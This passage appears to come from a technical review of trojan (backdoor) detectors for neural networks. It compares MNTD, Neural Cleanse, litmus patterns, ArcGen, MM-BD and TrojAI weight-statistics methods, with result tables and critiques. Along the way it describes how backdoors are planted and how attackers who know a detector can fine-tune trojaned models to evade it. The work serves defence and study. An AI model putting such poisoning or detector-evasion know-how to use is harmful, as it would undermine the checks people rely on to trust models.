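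This is equivalent to the Neural Cleanse formula, since a mask value of m(1 − α) there gives the same altered pixel. In the example, 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 is again 0.36. Both detectors therefore represent a trigger as a fixed pattern laid over the input with some opacity. Wang and colleagues used the formula to search a suspect model for a trigger, while Xu and colleagues used it to generate examples.

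Someone has to choose the ranges for a formula's free settings. The table lists the patch sizes and contents that Xu and colleagues sampled for each kind of data.

| Data | Size of the patch | Content of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Images (MNIST and CIFAR-10) | a square from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels | each pixel anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Spoken commands, one second long | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2 seconds | each signal value from 0 to 0.2 |
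| Records of electricity use | 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 consecutive hours | each value from 0 to 0.2 |
| Film reviews | one or two words | any words in the vocabulary |

The patch goes in a random place. For the first three kinds of data, the trigger has a 20% chance of covering the whole input instead, with a transparency between 0.8 and 0.95. A smaller patch is opaque with 25% probability and otherwise has a transparency between 0.5 and 0.8. The poisoned share of the training data ranges from 5% to 50%, and the trigger sends inputs of all classes to one randomly chosen target class.

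These choices determine what the detector learns from. The probabilities work out to about 20% of the trojaned shadow models having opaque patches, 60% having translucent patches and 20% having faint patterns over the whole input. No trigger moves, bends the image or depends on the input's content, and none affects only some classes.

### Tuning the queries

The second step is to train ten queries and a classifier together, much as Kolouri and colleagues did, except that the classifier is a small two-layer neural network. The queries start as random noise.

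Adjusting the queries requires access to the insides of the shadow models, which the defender has because the defender trained them. Judging a suspect model requires only its outputs on ten inputs, except with film reviews, where the defender needs more access. An optimiser can't make small changes to a word, so it tunes the numerical vectors that represent words inside the model. The defender must then be able to feed such vectors directly to the suspect model.

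When Xu and colleagues left the queries as noise and trained only the classifier, the AUC fell by up to 30 percentage points. The tuned queries for digit models consisted mostly of small local patterns, and the team suspects this is because most of the trojaned shadow models had small local triggers. If so, the queries were learned but still depended on the ranges from which the researchers chose to sample triggers.

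Research on tasks unrelated to trojans gives a reason to be careful with learned inputs. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, compared learned and random inputs and found that the two did about equally well across all the tasks. In one task, each model was a small network that stored a single picture of a garment, and the classifier had to identify the type of garment. It was right 78.4% of the time with 64 learned inputs and 83.2% with 64 random ones. Kahana and colleagues suspect that the learned inputs overfit.

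That finding doesn't apply directly to trojan detection, since both trojan-detection teams made the same comparison and found large gains from tuning the queries. A trojan affects a model's answers on very few inputs, so random inputs are a poor way to look for it. But an optimiser that can change every pixel of every query can also exploit accidental differences between the clean and trojaned shadow models.

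### MNTD against Neural Cleanse and three other detectors

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on nine combinations of task and attack. For each, they trained 256 trojaned target models and compared them with 256 clean ones. The patch attacks used opaque patches, and the blending attacks mixed a faint pattern into the whole input. The electricity models classified customers as households or small businesses, and the film-review models classified reviews as positive or negative.

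The table gives the AUCs, with a dash where a detector could not run. The second column of figures is for the one-class version of MNTD, which was trained without trojaned models.

| Task and attack | MNTD | One-class MNTD | Neural Cleanse | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signature | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Digits, blending | 1.00 | 0.50 or less | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.50 or less | 0.66 |
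| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, blending | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Speech, patch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.50 or less | 0.90 |
| Speech, blending | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.50 or less | 0.86 |
| Electricity, patch | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 or less |
| Electricity, blending | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.93 | 0.50 or less | 0.50 or less |
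| Film reviews, patch | 0.89 | 0.50 or less | – | 0.88 | 0.96 | – |

MNTD's AUCs range from 0.892 to 0.9999 and average 0.97. It scored highest on every task except film reviews, where Spectral Signature did better but needed the attacker's training data.

Three of the competing detectors were designed for other tasks. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signature look for poisoned examples in a training set, and STRIP checks individual inputs while a model is in use. Xu and colleagues had to convert each method's outputs into a score for a whole model, in two cases by averaging over the training data. They acknowledge that it would be unfair to conclude from this comparison that Spectral Signature and STRIP don't work. They also had to write their own versions of all three, because only the code for Neural Cleanse was public.

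Neural Cleanse is the fair comparison because it is meant to judge whole models. It could not run on the electricity or film-review tasks because each has only two classes. Its other results don't follow the pattern its assumption predicts. It did well on blended speech triggers that covered the whole recording, but hardly better than chance on small opaque patches in CIFAR-10 models, which Wang and colleagues designed it to find. One possible cause of the CIFAR-10 result is that the models were weak. They classified only 61% of clean images correctly, so they may have been easy to push into any class, which would make the target class stand out less.

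The tests also favoured MNTD because the target models' attacks came from the same ranges of settings as the shadow models' attacks. Xu and colleagues made sure that the two groups shared no exact combination of settings, but a 3 × 3 patch in one corner and a 4 × 4 patch in another are not very different trojans. About 20% of the trojaned shadow models had the opaque patches of the first attack, and on most tasks another 20% had the faint patterns of the second.

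MNTD is faster than Neural Cleanse only when the defender has many models to inspect. MNTD took 2.6 milliseconds to inspect a digit model and Neural Cleanse took 57 seconds, but training MNTD's shadow models and classifier took about 14 hours. By those figures, a defender would have to inspect about 860 models of the same task before MNTD saved any time. Training fewer shadow models would lower that number, and the team reports good results with only 128 of each kind.

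### Trojans outside the sampled ranges

Xu and colleagues then changed one thing at a time, and these experiments are the best evidence in the paper for learned detection.

They first tried unfamiliar trigger shapes: an apple, a heart, a diagonal line, a watermark, and marks in the corners. The AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on digit models and between 0.89 and 0.98 on CIFAR-10 models. The team calls these shapes new partly because they change many more pixels than a 5 × 5 square does. However, a fifth of the trojaned shadow models had triggers that changed every pixel, so the new triggers fell within the range of sizes already used in training.

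Scattered triggers were a better test because every patch in the shadow models was a single connected piece. For images, the team altered one pixel in each corner. For film reviews, they added "yes" at the start and "oh" at the end. For electricity data, they set weekday consumption between 9 and 10 a.m. to zero. The AUC was at least 0.93 on all five tasks.

All-to-all attacks violated a different assumption because they have no single target class, while every shadow trojan had one. MNTD scored 0.9995 on digits, 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on electricity. Neural Cleanse scored 0.51 and 0.52 on the two image tasks, as expected for a method that needs one class to stand out. The speech and film-review models aren't in this comparison because the attack rarely worked on them.

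Two other attacks insert the trojan in new ways. A parameter attack starts from a finished model, computes a trigger that suits it, and retrains the model on artificial data. A latent attack stays dormant until the victim adapts the model. On the two image tasks, MNTD's AUC was 0.9999 and 0.99 for parameter attacks, and 0.99 and 0.93 for latent attacks. Neural Cleanse did fairly well on latent attacks, at 0.95 and 0.84, but was at or near chance on parameter attacks. The latent attack results are stronger evidence because other researchers published that attack after Xu and colleagues had first proposed MNTD.

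MNTD also tolerates some mismatch between the defender's data and the target model's training data. When the team trained the shadow models on a different collection of handwritten digits, the AUC on MNIST models was still about 0.99. For CIFAR-10, they substituted ten classes from Tiny-ImageNet, such as rockets for aeroplanes and camels for horses, and the AUC was 0.83 for patch triggers and 0.94 for blended triggers.

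So the detector had learned something broader than the triggers in its training set. In most of these tests, though, only one property of the attack was new. The parameter and latent attacks still used small square triggers, and the all-to-all attacks used small patches. The target networks also had the same architecture as the shadow models, except in a separate experiment on unseen architectures, where the AUCs were between 0.81 and 0.90.

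### Training without trojaned examples

The one-class version of MNTD is the closest thing in either paper to a detector without assumptions about trojans. The defender trains only clean shadow models, and the optimiser adjusts the classifier's weights θ, the queries and a cut-off ρ to minimise

½‖θ‖² + (1/ν) × average of max(0, ρ − score) − ρ

The average runs over the clean shadow models. The first term keeps the weights small, the middle term penalises each clean model whose score falls below the cut-off, and the last term rewards a high cut-off. ν sets the balance between them. Together they produce a tight boundary around the clean models, and a suspect model outside it counts as trojaned.

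This worked very well on electricity models, with AUCs of 0.94 and 1.00, and reasonably well on speech. It did poorly on images, and no better than guessing on blended digit triggers and film reviews. It was at chance or worse against parameter attacks on both image tasks. It also had some surprising successes, including an AUC of 0.97 on all-to-all attacks in digit models, so clean examples alone are sometimes enough. Xu and colleagues left explaining this pattern to future work.

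The accuracy gap between the defender's shadow models and the attacker's target models doesn't explain the one-class version's results well. If clean shadow models are much less accurate than clean target models, a clean target also looks unusual, so a larger gap should make detection harder. But the one-class version failed on film reviews, where the gap was smallest (73% accuracy against 75%), and did best on electricity, where the gap was among the largest.

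The comparison gives a rough measure of what the trojaned examples contribute. Both versions had ten tuned queries and a two-layer classifier. Adding 2,048 trojaned models, and a training objective that could use them, raised the AUC from chance to 0.9999 on blended digit triggers and from chance to 0.89 on film reviews. It added almost nothing on electricity. So for the image tasks, most of the detector's ability came from examples that its designers had specified in detail, including the width of the patch.

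Xu and colleagues respond that if a new kind of trojan doesn't fit the formula, the defender can widen the sampling to include it. But the defender can do this only if someone already knows about the new trojan.

Later detectors also learn from shadow models that the defender designs. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) describes a detector that adapts each model to a second task before examining its outputs, which neither of the 2019 methods does. But the defender still trains the clean and trojaned shadow models, and chooses the attack and the share of poisoned data.

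### Attackers who know the detector

A learned detector is a neural network, so an attacker who obtains it can study its weaknesses. Both teams considered an attacker with complete knowledge of the tuned inputs and the classifier. This attacker evaded the litmus patterns, and always evaded the plain version of MNTD with almost no loss in the trojaned model's performance.

Kolouri and colleagues think an attacker would often not have this much access in practice. They also found that the evasive models' outputs differed from those of both clean and ordinary trojaned models, so a defender who knew about the evasion could probably train a better classifier.

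Xu and colleagues built a randomised version of MNTD in response. The defender draws the classifier's weights at random, keeps them secret and fixed, and tunes only the queries to work with them. An attacker who knows the procedure can practise against another random draw but can't know the defender's weights. Against such an attacker, the AUC was between 0.76 and 0.97 across the nine combinations of task and trojan attack.

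With no such attacker, the randomised version averaged 0.96, about a point below the original, and did better on three of the nine combinations. A meta-classifier with random weights therefore works nearly as well as a trained one if the queries are optimised for it, so most of what MNTD learns must be in the queries.

### Later tests of MNTD

Qiu, Ma and colleagues, who were not part of the original team, found a serious weakness in MNTD. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), they reran its public code with simple triggers of the kind it was meant to detect.

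Qiu and colleagues first examined the threshold for calling a model trojaned. Computing an AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a buyer needs one to classify a single model. The public code used the median score of the test models, which a buyer wouldn't have. When they used the median score of the shadow models instead, accuracy fell to between 49.8% and 52.5% in tests where half the models were trojaned.

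The scores had shifted as a group between the shadow and test models. For one digit detector, the median was −4.69 on the shadow models and 15.70 on the test models, so a cut-off chosen on the shadow models would flag nearly every test model. The detector could still rank trojaned models above clean ones very well, so it can have an AUC near 1 and an accuracy near 50%.

To find out why the scores moved, Qiu and colleagues varied how the test models were trained, and found that better-trained models scored higher. The original code trained the models for four epochs, or passes through the data. When they trained the clean CIFAR-10 models for eight epochs and left the trojaned ones at four, the AUC for patch attacks fell from 0.96 to 0.50. Smaller batches and more training data, which also bring a model closer to its final state, had similar effects.

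They then trained 40 larger networks (VGG11) until the networks stopped improving. The AUC was 0.43. When they doubled the training time of only the clean models, the AUC fell to 0.13, meaning a clean model outscored a trojaned one in 87% of pairs.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the detector may be responding mainly to how thoroughly a model has learned. A trojaned model always learns its trigger well, even when training is so short that the main task is only partly learned, and this could make it look like a better-trained model.

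Training time clearly affects the detector's score, enough to outweigh the effect of a trojan, but it is less certain whether the detector responds to anything else. In the most dramatic experiments, the clean models had more training than the trojaned ones, which biases the test against the detector. The VGG11 models with equal training are a fairer case, but there were only 40 of them and their architecture was also new to the detector. In the original experiments, clean and trojaned targets had the same training settings for the patch and blending attacks, so MNTD did detect some consequence of the poisoning there.

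This makes the parameter-attack results look weaker. In that attack, the attacker takes a finished model and trains it further, so some of the near-perfect AUC may come from detecting the extra training rather than the trojan. Neither team's experiments separate the two effects.

The dependence on training time is a different sort of bias from the one Xu and colleagues set out to avoid. They trained thousands of models briefly to save time, and the optimiser found a signal that held within that collection, without anyone deciding that well-trained models are suspicious. Training every shadow model to completion would remove this bias but take much longer. Qiu and colleagues put the time to fully train one ResNet50 at about an hour, so training 4,096 of them on a single machine would take about 170 days.

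Qiu and colleagues rated MNTD the least robust of the three detectors they examined and Neural Cleanse the most robust. Even so, Neural Cleanse misjudged at least one model in seven of the eight combinations of large network and dataset they tried. MNTD has also done poorly on unfamiliar kinds of model in other studies. *TrojanDec* (2025) reports that MNTD's accuracy was between 50.5% and 55.7% on trojaned encoders, which are networks that turn images into features for other people's classifiers. Yang and colleagues found that both MNTD and the litmus patterns fell close to chance on some architectures missing from their training sets.

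Some trojans also don't fit the trigger formula because they add no pattern to the image. In a semantic backdoor, the attacker teaches the model to put some natural but unrelated kind of image into a chosen class. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, point out that the designers of the litmus patterns never tested them on semantic backdoors, and report that detectors made for trigger patterns don't work well on these attacks.

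Their own method still relies on example models, but needs fewer than 30 instead of more than 1,000. It measures how far a suspect model is from clean models trained on the same data with the same settings, and uses trojaned examples to help set the cut-off. Matching the training should prevent the problem that Qiu and colleagues found. This matching is possible because the inspector is a consumer-protection authority that orders the model, supplies the data and knows the training settings. A buyer who downloads a finished model usually has neither the data nor the settings.

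## Learned detectors on unfamiliar architectures: ArcGen

Published results seem to conflict on how well learned detectors work on architectures missing from their training sets. Xu and colleagues reported AUCs between 0.81 and 0.90 for MNTD. Yang and colleagues found that MNTD and the litmus patterns often did little better than guessing, and they built another learned detector, ArcGen, to solve this problem.

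### Two tests of MNTD

Xu and colleagues used models that classify ImageNet photographs as dogs or cats, in six architectures: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, DenseNet-169, MobileNet v2 and GoogLeNet. In each test, they trained MNTD on shadow models of five architectures and tested it on 16 clean and 16 trojaned models of the sixth. They had 32 clean and 32 trojaned shadow models per architecture, which makes 320 across the five training architectures, although the paper gives the total as 640.

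The AUCs averaged 0.85. This good result doesn't seem to be explained by test architectures resembling training architectures from the same family. The AUCs were 0.88 for MobileNet and 0.86 for GoogLeNet, which had no close relatives in the training set, but averaged 0.84 for the ResNets and DenseNets.

With so few test models, though, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.07, so the true value for any one architecture could easily be 0.1 higher or lower. The test trojans also came from the same distribution as the training trojans. And the experiment has no result for a familiar architecture, so we can't tell how much less accurate detection is on unfamiliar ones.

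Yang and colleagues tested detectors on both familiar and unfamiliar architectures, using models that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs. They trained the detectors on three architectures: a simple convolutional network, SENet18 and ResNet18. The unfamiliar ones were MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, all designed to need little computation. They used 256 clean and 256 trojaned models of each training architecture, eight times as many as in the dogs-and-cats test. For traffic-sign models with patch triggers, MNTD's AUC averaged 0.91 on the familiar architectures and 0.53 on the unfamiliar ones.

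The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they differ in the number of training architectures, the number of classes and the size of the models. Yang and colleagues also tested MNTD on ten ImageNet classes, again with three training architectures. Its AUCs for patch triggers were all between 0.73 and 0.88, not far below the original range. Three training architectures can therefore be enough for MNTD to do fairly well on ImageNet, so the collapse on traffic signs must have some other cause.

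### How architecture affects a model's outputs

Yang and colleagues fed the same queries to models of different architectures and plotted the outputs. The models clustered by architecture, and the unfamiliar architectures lay away from the familiar ones. Even clean models trained on the same traffic-sign data differed in accuracy, from 92.3% for the simple network to 97.0% for ResNet18. They conclude that a detector working directly on the outputs learns to separate clean from trojaned models only within the clusters it has seen.

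This is probably right, but a simple shift in scores can't be the whole explanation, since it would leave the AUC within each architecture unchanged. A trojan must change the outputs of the new architecture in a different way, or in a range where the classifier doesn't respond to the change.

### How ArcGen works

ArcGen keeps the tuned queries and adds a small neural network, called the alignment layers, between the suspect model's outputs and the classifier:

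e = A(model(queries))

score = h(e)

Here A is the alignment layers, e is the list of features and h is the classifier. With ten queries and ten classes, A would take in 100 numbers, expand them to 400 and then reduce them back to 100. The aim is for e to depend on whether the model is trojaned but not on its architecture.

To enforce this, the designers add a second classifier, the architecture discriminator, which tries to identify the architecture from e. Training pits the two against each other. The discriminator minimises its own cross-entropy, L_arch, while the queries and alignment layers minimise

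L_trojan − λ · L_arch

L_trojan is the usual penalty for a wrong verdict, and λ, which the team set to 1, balances the two terms. Because of the minus sign, training favours features that make the discriminator fail. With three equally common architectures, a discriminator that gives the right one a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of −ln 0.9, or 0.11. If the features contain no information about the architecture, the discriminator can do no better than give each one a probability of one third, and its penalty rises to ln 3, or 1.10.

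Hiding the architecture this way makes features from different architectures look alike overall, but it doesn't ensure that a particular trojan looks the same in each architecture. So the defender inserts the same trojan, with the same trigger and target class, into one model of each training architecture. Every five passes through the data, the optimiser also reduces the cosine distance between the features of these matched models. Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them.

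Finally, Yang and colleagues add a step that sets a random selection of each example model's weights to zero during training. They call this architecture randomisation and hope it imitates unfamiliar designs, although zeroing some of a ResNet's weights does not give it a different architecture.

ArcGen creates its trojaned examples using MNTD's method of random patches and faint overlays. ArcGen needs much more data than MNTD did, since its defender has 45% of the original training set instead of 2%. Training the 1,536 example models for one dataset took about 48 hours on eight graphics cards, but the defender doesn't have to repeat this for each new architecture.

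### Results on unfamiliar architectures

The full evaluation covers 16,896 models. The next table shows AUCs averaged over the three small-image datasets. Each cell gives the average for the three familiar architectures, then for the three unfamiliar ones. "Overlay" means a faint pattern blended into the whole image.

| Dataset and trigger | MNTD | Litmus patterns | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, patch | 0.91 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.49 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
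| Traffic signs, overlay | 0.91 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.47 | 0.99 / 0.80 |
| MNIST, patch | 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.81 |
| MNIST, overlay | 0.95 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.95 / 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.69 / 0.56 | 0.63 / 0.51 | 0.93 / 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, overlay | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.89 |

ArcGen clearly does better than MNTD on unfamiliar architectures, with an average AUC gain of about 23 percentage points across those in the table. Its advertised gain of "up to 42.5%" is the best case and matches the 42.5-point difference for traffic-sign overlays in MobileNetV2 models, where MNTD's AUC was 0.546 and ArcGen's was 0.971. On ShuffleNetV2 digit models with patches, the gain was less than half a point.

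ArcGen did worst on traffic-sign models with the EfficientNetB0 architecture, with an AUC of 0.62 for patches and 0.57 for overlays. Yang and colleagues call this an isolated case because ArcGen did better on EfficientNetB0 models for the other datasets, but its AUC for CIFAR-10 patches on that architecture was still only 0.75.

ArcGen also doesn't seem to remove the architecture's influence completely. For CIFAR-10 patches, its AUC averaged 0.88 when the six architectures were measured separately, but the paper reports 0.80 for all of them together. This is probably because the combined AUC also compares clean models of one architecture with trojaned models of another, so it falls if some architectures generally score higher. A buyer who uses one cut-off for every architecture would have the same problem.

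### Removing ArcGen's parts

Yang and colleagues retrained the detector on traffic signs with parts missing. These are the AUCs for patch triggers.

| Version | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ArcGen | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| No matching of identical trojans | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| No penalty for revealing the architecture | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Neither of these two | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
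| No random masking | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| No alignment layers | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The penalty and the matching can largely replace each other. Removing one has a modest effect, but removing both lowers the average AUC on unfamiliar architectures to 0.53, the same as MNTD's. A larger network between the outputs and the verdict therefore doesn't help unless training also pushes it to ignore the architecture.

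Without the alignment layers, ArcGen failed even on familiar architectures, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.53, much worse than plain MNTD. The team moved these layers into the final classifier to keep the detector the same size. The discriminator then worked directly on the models' outputs, and tuning the queries alone couldn't hide the architecture. Training never converged.

### Choosing the training architectures

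The designers' choice of example architectures also has a large effect. Yang and colleagues trained the detectors on eight combinations of architectures and tested each on traffic-sign models with patch triggers. The table shows the AUCs for EfficientNetB0, which was never in the training set.

| Training architectures | MNTD | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, SENet18 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Simple, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
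| Simple, MobileNetV2 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Simple, MobileNetV2, SENet18 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Simple, MobileNetV2, ResNet18 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18, MobileNetV2, SENet18 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| All four | 0.56 | 0.73 |

ArcGen had an AUC of at least 0.73 whenever MobileNetV2 was in the training set, and at most 0.62 when it wasn't. A likely reason is that EfficientNetB0 uses much the same kind of building block as MobileNetV2, which made it less unfamiliar when MobileNetV2 was in the training set.

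Training on more architectures can also make the detector worse. Adding the simple network to the best combination lowered ArcGen's AUC from 0.90 to 0.73 and MNTD's from 0.68 to 0.56. Yang and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Perhaps the simple network is so different from the others that the features common to all four are less useful.

This may also explain why MNTD did better on ImageNet. The team left the simple network out of that test because its accuracy on ImageNet was too low, and trained the detectors on ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. All the architectures in the original dogs-and-cats test were also modern and fairly large.

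### Unfamiliar attacks and image classes

Yang and colleagues tested ArcGen on three attacks that were not in its training set. SIG adds faint stripes to the whole image, WaNet warps the image slightly, and BppAttack reduces the number of colours. MNTD's trigger formula can represent the stripes, but not the warping or the colour reduction, because those two changes depend on the image's content.

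The older detectors also detected these attacks well on familiar architectures. MNTD had AUCs of 0.98 and 0.93 for SIG trojans in SENet18 and ResNet18 digit models, compared with 0.97 and 0.95 for ArcGen. All three learned detectors had AUCs of at least 0.84 on WaNet and BppAttack in the same two architectures. On unfamiliar architectures, MNTD's AUC for SIG fell to between 0.69 and 0.82, while ArcGen's was between 0.88 and 0.90. In these tests, a new architecture lowered MNTD's AUC more than a new trigger did.

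The detectors may have done well on WaNet and BppAttack by picking up differences in training rather than the trojan itself. Both attacks change how the model is trained, and Qiu and colleagues showed that MNTD's scores depend heavily on training.

ArcGen was less reliable when the task changed. When the team trained it on models of ten ImageNet classes and tested it on models of ten other classes, its AUC for patches was between 0.73 and 0.83 on the five unfamiliar architectures, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 when the classes stayed the same. MNTD scored between 0.57 and 0.76 on the new classes.

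An attacker who knows the whole detector can also weaken it considerably. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned trojaned models to get the same score from ArcGen as clean ones, ArcGen's AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.84, depending on the architecture. MNTD's AUC against the same kind of attack was between 0.39 and 0.63.

### MM-BD, a hand-designed rival

For a comparison with a hand-written rule, Yang and colleagues chose MM-BD, a detector that doesn't learn from example models. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, start from the idea that a trojaned model can become unusually confident in the attacker's target class. The margin of a class is its raw score minus the highest raw score of any other class. For each class c, the detector searches for the input x that gives the largest margin:

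r_c = max over x of [g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)]

Here g_c(x) is the model's raw score for class c. The search starts from 30 random images, adjusts their pixels to increase the margin, and keeps the best result. It needs no clean images or assumptions about the trigger's shape.

A simplified case shows why the target's margin should be large. Suppose the raw scores are linear in the pixels, and the model classifies every training image with a margin of at least τ. For a clean stop sign, "stop" beats "speed limit" by at least τ. After the attacker adds the trigger, "speed limit" beats "stop" by at least τ. The trigger has therefore changed the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ. Real networks aren't linear, but Wang and colleagues argue that training repeatedly on the same trigger has a similar effect, because it raises the target's score and lowers the others.

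To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, the detector fits a probability distribution to the other classes' margins and calculates

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K − 1)

K is the number of classes, and H(r_max) is the probability that an ordinary class has a margin no larger than r_max. The detector flags the model if p is below 0.05. In a ten-class model, H(r_max) = 0.99 gives p = 0.086, which is too high to flag the model, while 0.999 gives p = 0.009. The exponent corrects for how often the largest of several ordinary margins is fairly large.

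The rule can miss an all-to-all attack, which leaves no ordinary classes for comparison, and it can mistake a clean model for a trojaned one if the model was trained on far more images of one class than of the others. Wang and colleagues also showed that an attacker who controls training can hide the large margin, though the model loses some accuracy.

In their own CIFAR-10 tests on ResNet-18 models, MM-BD detected between 77% and 100% of trojaned models, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones. MNTD detected between 7% and 87% and wrongly flagged 27%. MNTD did worst on triggers that slightly changed a single pixel.

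Yang and colleagues then tested MM-BD on several architectures. The table gives the average AUCs for patch triggers on the three architectures that the learned detectors were not trained on.

| Dataset | Litmus patterns | MNTD | MM-BD | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| MNIST | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

MM-BD beat both older learned detectors on every dataset but lost to ArcGen. It also did much worse on these three architectures than on SENet18 and ResNet18, where its AUCs on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 were between 0.94 and 0.96. MM-BD has no training set, so its drop in performance can't be due to architectures missing from its training. Some of the learned detectors' drop may therefore also occur because trojans in these architectures are harder to detect.

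Whether a detector has trained on an architecture still matters a great deal. When Yang and colleagues added MobileNetV2 to MNTD's original three training architectures, MNTD's AUC on MobileNetV2 traffic-sign models rose from 0.57 to 0.87. There is no such comparison on traffic signs for EfficientNetB0 and ShuffleNetV2, so the two causes are harder to separate for those architectures.

Learned detectors had their clearest advantage over the hand-designed MM-BD on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small tiles. ArcGen trained only on convolutional networks, but it detected patch triggers in three ImageNet transformers with AUCs of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.88. MM-BD was close to chance on all three, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53. MNTD, which lacks ArcGen's additions, scored at least 0.73, so most of the advantage over MM-BD doesn't depend on them.

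### Did ArcGen avoid human biases?

Yang and colleagues' results don't support their explanation that ArcGen outperforms MM-BD because it learns the detection function automatically, "avoiding human biases in design". MNTD and the litmus patterns also learned their detection functions automatically, but on the three small-image datasets they did worse than MM-BD on unfamiliar architectures. On traffic signs, ArcGen also did worse than MM-BD on unfamiliar architectures when the team removed its two penalties, although it still learned its queries and classifier from the same example models.

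The difference came from the designers' knowledge that architecture was causing errors. They labelled each example model with its architecture, inserted matching trojans across architectures, and wrote two penalties to make the detector ignore architecture. The original training objective would not have led to this, because a detector that used architecture could still fit its training set well.

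ArcGen therefore relies on the assumption that the same trojan affects a model's outputs in much the same way in every architecture. Yang and colleagues tested this by playing an attacker who tries to make the trojan's features depend on the architecture. The resulting models worked normally on clean images, but their triggers almost never worked. They take this as a sign that most trojan features are the same across architectures. One failed attack on three architectures is only modest evidence, since another attacker might find a better way to train the models.

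The traces that trojans leave in a model's weights are less uniform. Yu and colleagues, who designed the weight-based detector DFBScanner, examined an overlay trojan in two architectures. In a ResNet18 model, the trojan gave the target class the largest bias but didn't noticeably raise its weights, while in a GoogLeNet model it gave the target class the largest weights. They responded by writing more indicators and choosing among them for each architecture. ArcGen's designers instead left the optimiser to find features that work across architectures, so they didn't have to specify those features themselves. This is an advantage of learning, and the transformer results suggest that such features can work well beyond the training set.

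But the designers have to know which differences the detector should ignore. ArcGen doesn't work on a model with a different number of classes from its training models, because the alignment layers expect a fixed number of outputs. Yang and colleagues say the defender must retrain the detector in such cases and leave a more flexible version to future work.

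## Weight statistics against learned weight features in TrojAI

ArcGen's designers learned from failed tests that their detector should ignore a model's architecture. Designers of detectors that read a model's weights can know in advance, from algebra, that the order of neurons in a hidden layer should be ignored, because changing it doesn't change what the network does. Two teams in the TrojAI programme built detectors around this. One chose statistics that mostly don't depend on the order, and the other trained a network to learn order-independent features. Both teams entered the same round, on models that detect malware in PDF files, so their results offer one of the closest available comparisons of designed and learned features.

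### How TrojAI ran its tests

IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022 to cover more kinds of model and the removal of trojans. The programme's web page, *TrojAI*, lists ARM, Peraton, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) as the lead contractors.

Each round had its own collection of clean and trojaned models. A team packed its detector into a single file and sent it to NIST, which ran it on the secret test models in a virtual machine with no network connection. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST didn't send the test models to the teams because people could then have examined them by hand, and the programme wanted detectors that work without human help. NIST also ran submissions on the public training models, to see how much better they did there than on the secret ones.

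The first TrojAI rounds used image classifiers. Later ones added text models, object detectors, game-playing agents and malware detectors. NIST also gave the teams fewer training models over time, to encourage detectors that need few examples. A sentiment-classification round in March 2021 had 1,656 training models, the PDF round in December 2022 had 120, and a language-model round on removing trojans in October 2024 had two. Smaller training sets disadvantage any detector whose decision rule has to be fitted to examples.

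### ICSI's weight statistics

ICSI's detector never runs the suspect model. It takes each layer's weights and computes a list of summary numbers that the team chose in advance:

- the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation, plus measures of how lopsided and heavy-tailed the distribution is
- norms, which measure the overall size of the weights
- the largest singular values, and quantities derived from them.

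A layer's weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. A layer with singular values of 5, 4 and 3 has a stable rank of (25 + 16 + 9) / 25 = 2. If a trojan strengthens one direction so that the values become 10, 4 and 3, the stable rank falls to (100 + 16 + 9) / 100 = 1.25, because a single direction now dominates the layer.

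The team computed these numbers either for a whole layer or separately for each channel, which is a slice of the layer's weights. Channel statistics can reveal a small local change that a layer's average would hide, but there are many more of them. A convolutional layer's weights form a four-dimensional block, which has to be flattened into a matrix before its singular values can be computed. The choice of flattening changes the singular values but not the mean or maximum of the weights.

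A standard classifier, such as a random forest or gradient-boosted decision trees, then learns from the round's training models which combinations of statistics are suspicious. ICSI's method therefore combines hand-chosen features with a learned decision rule.

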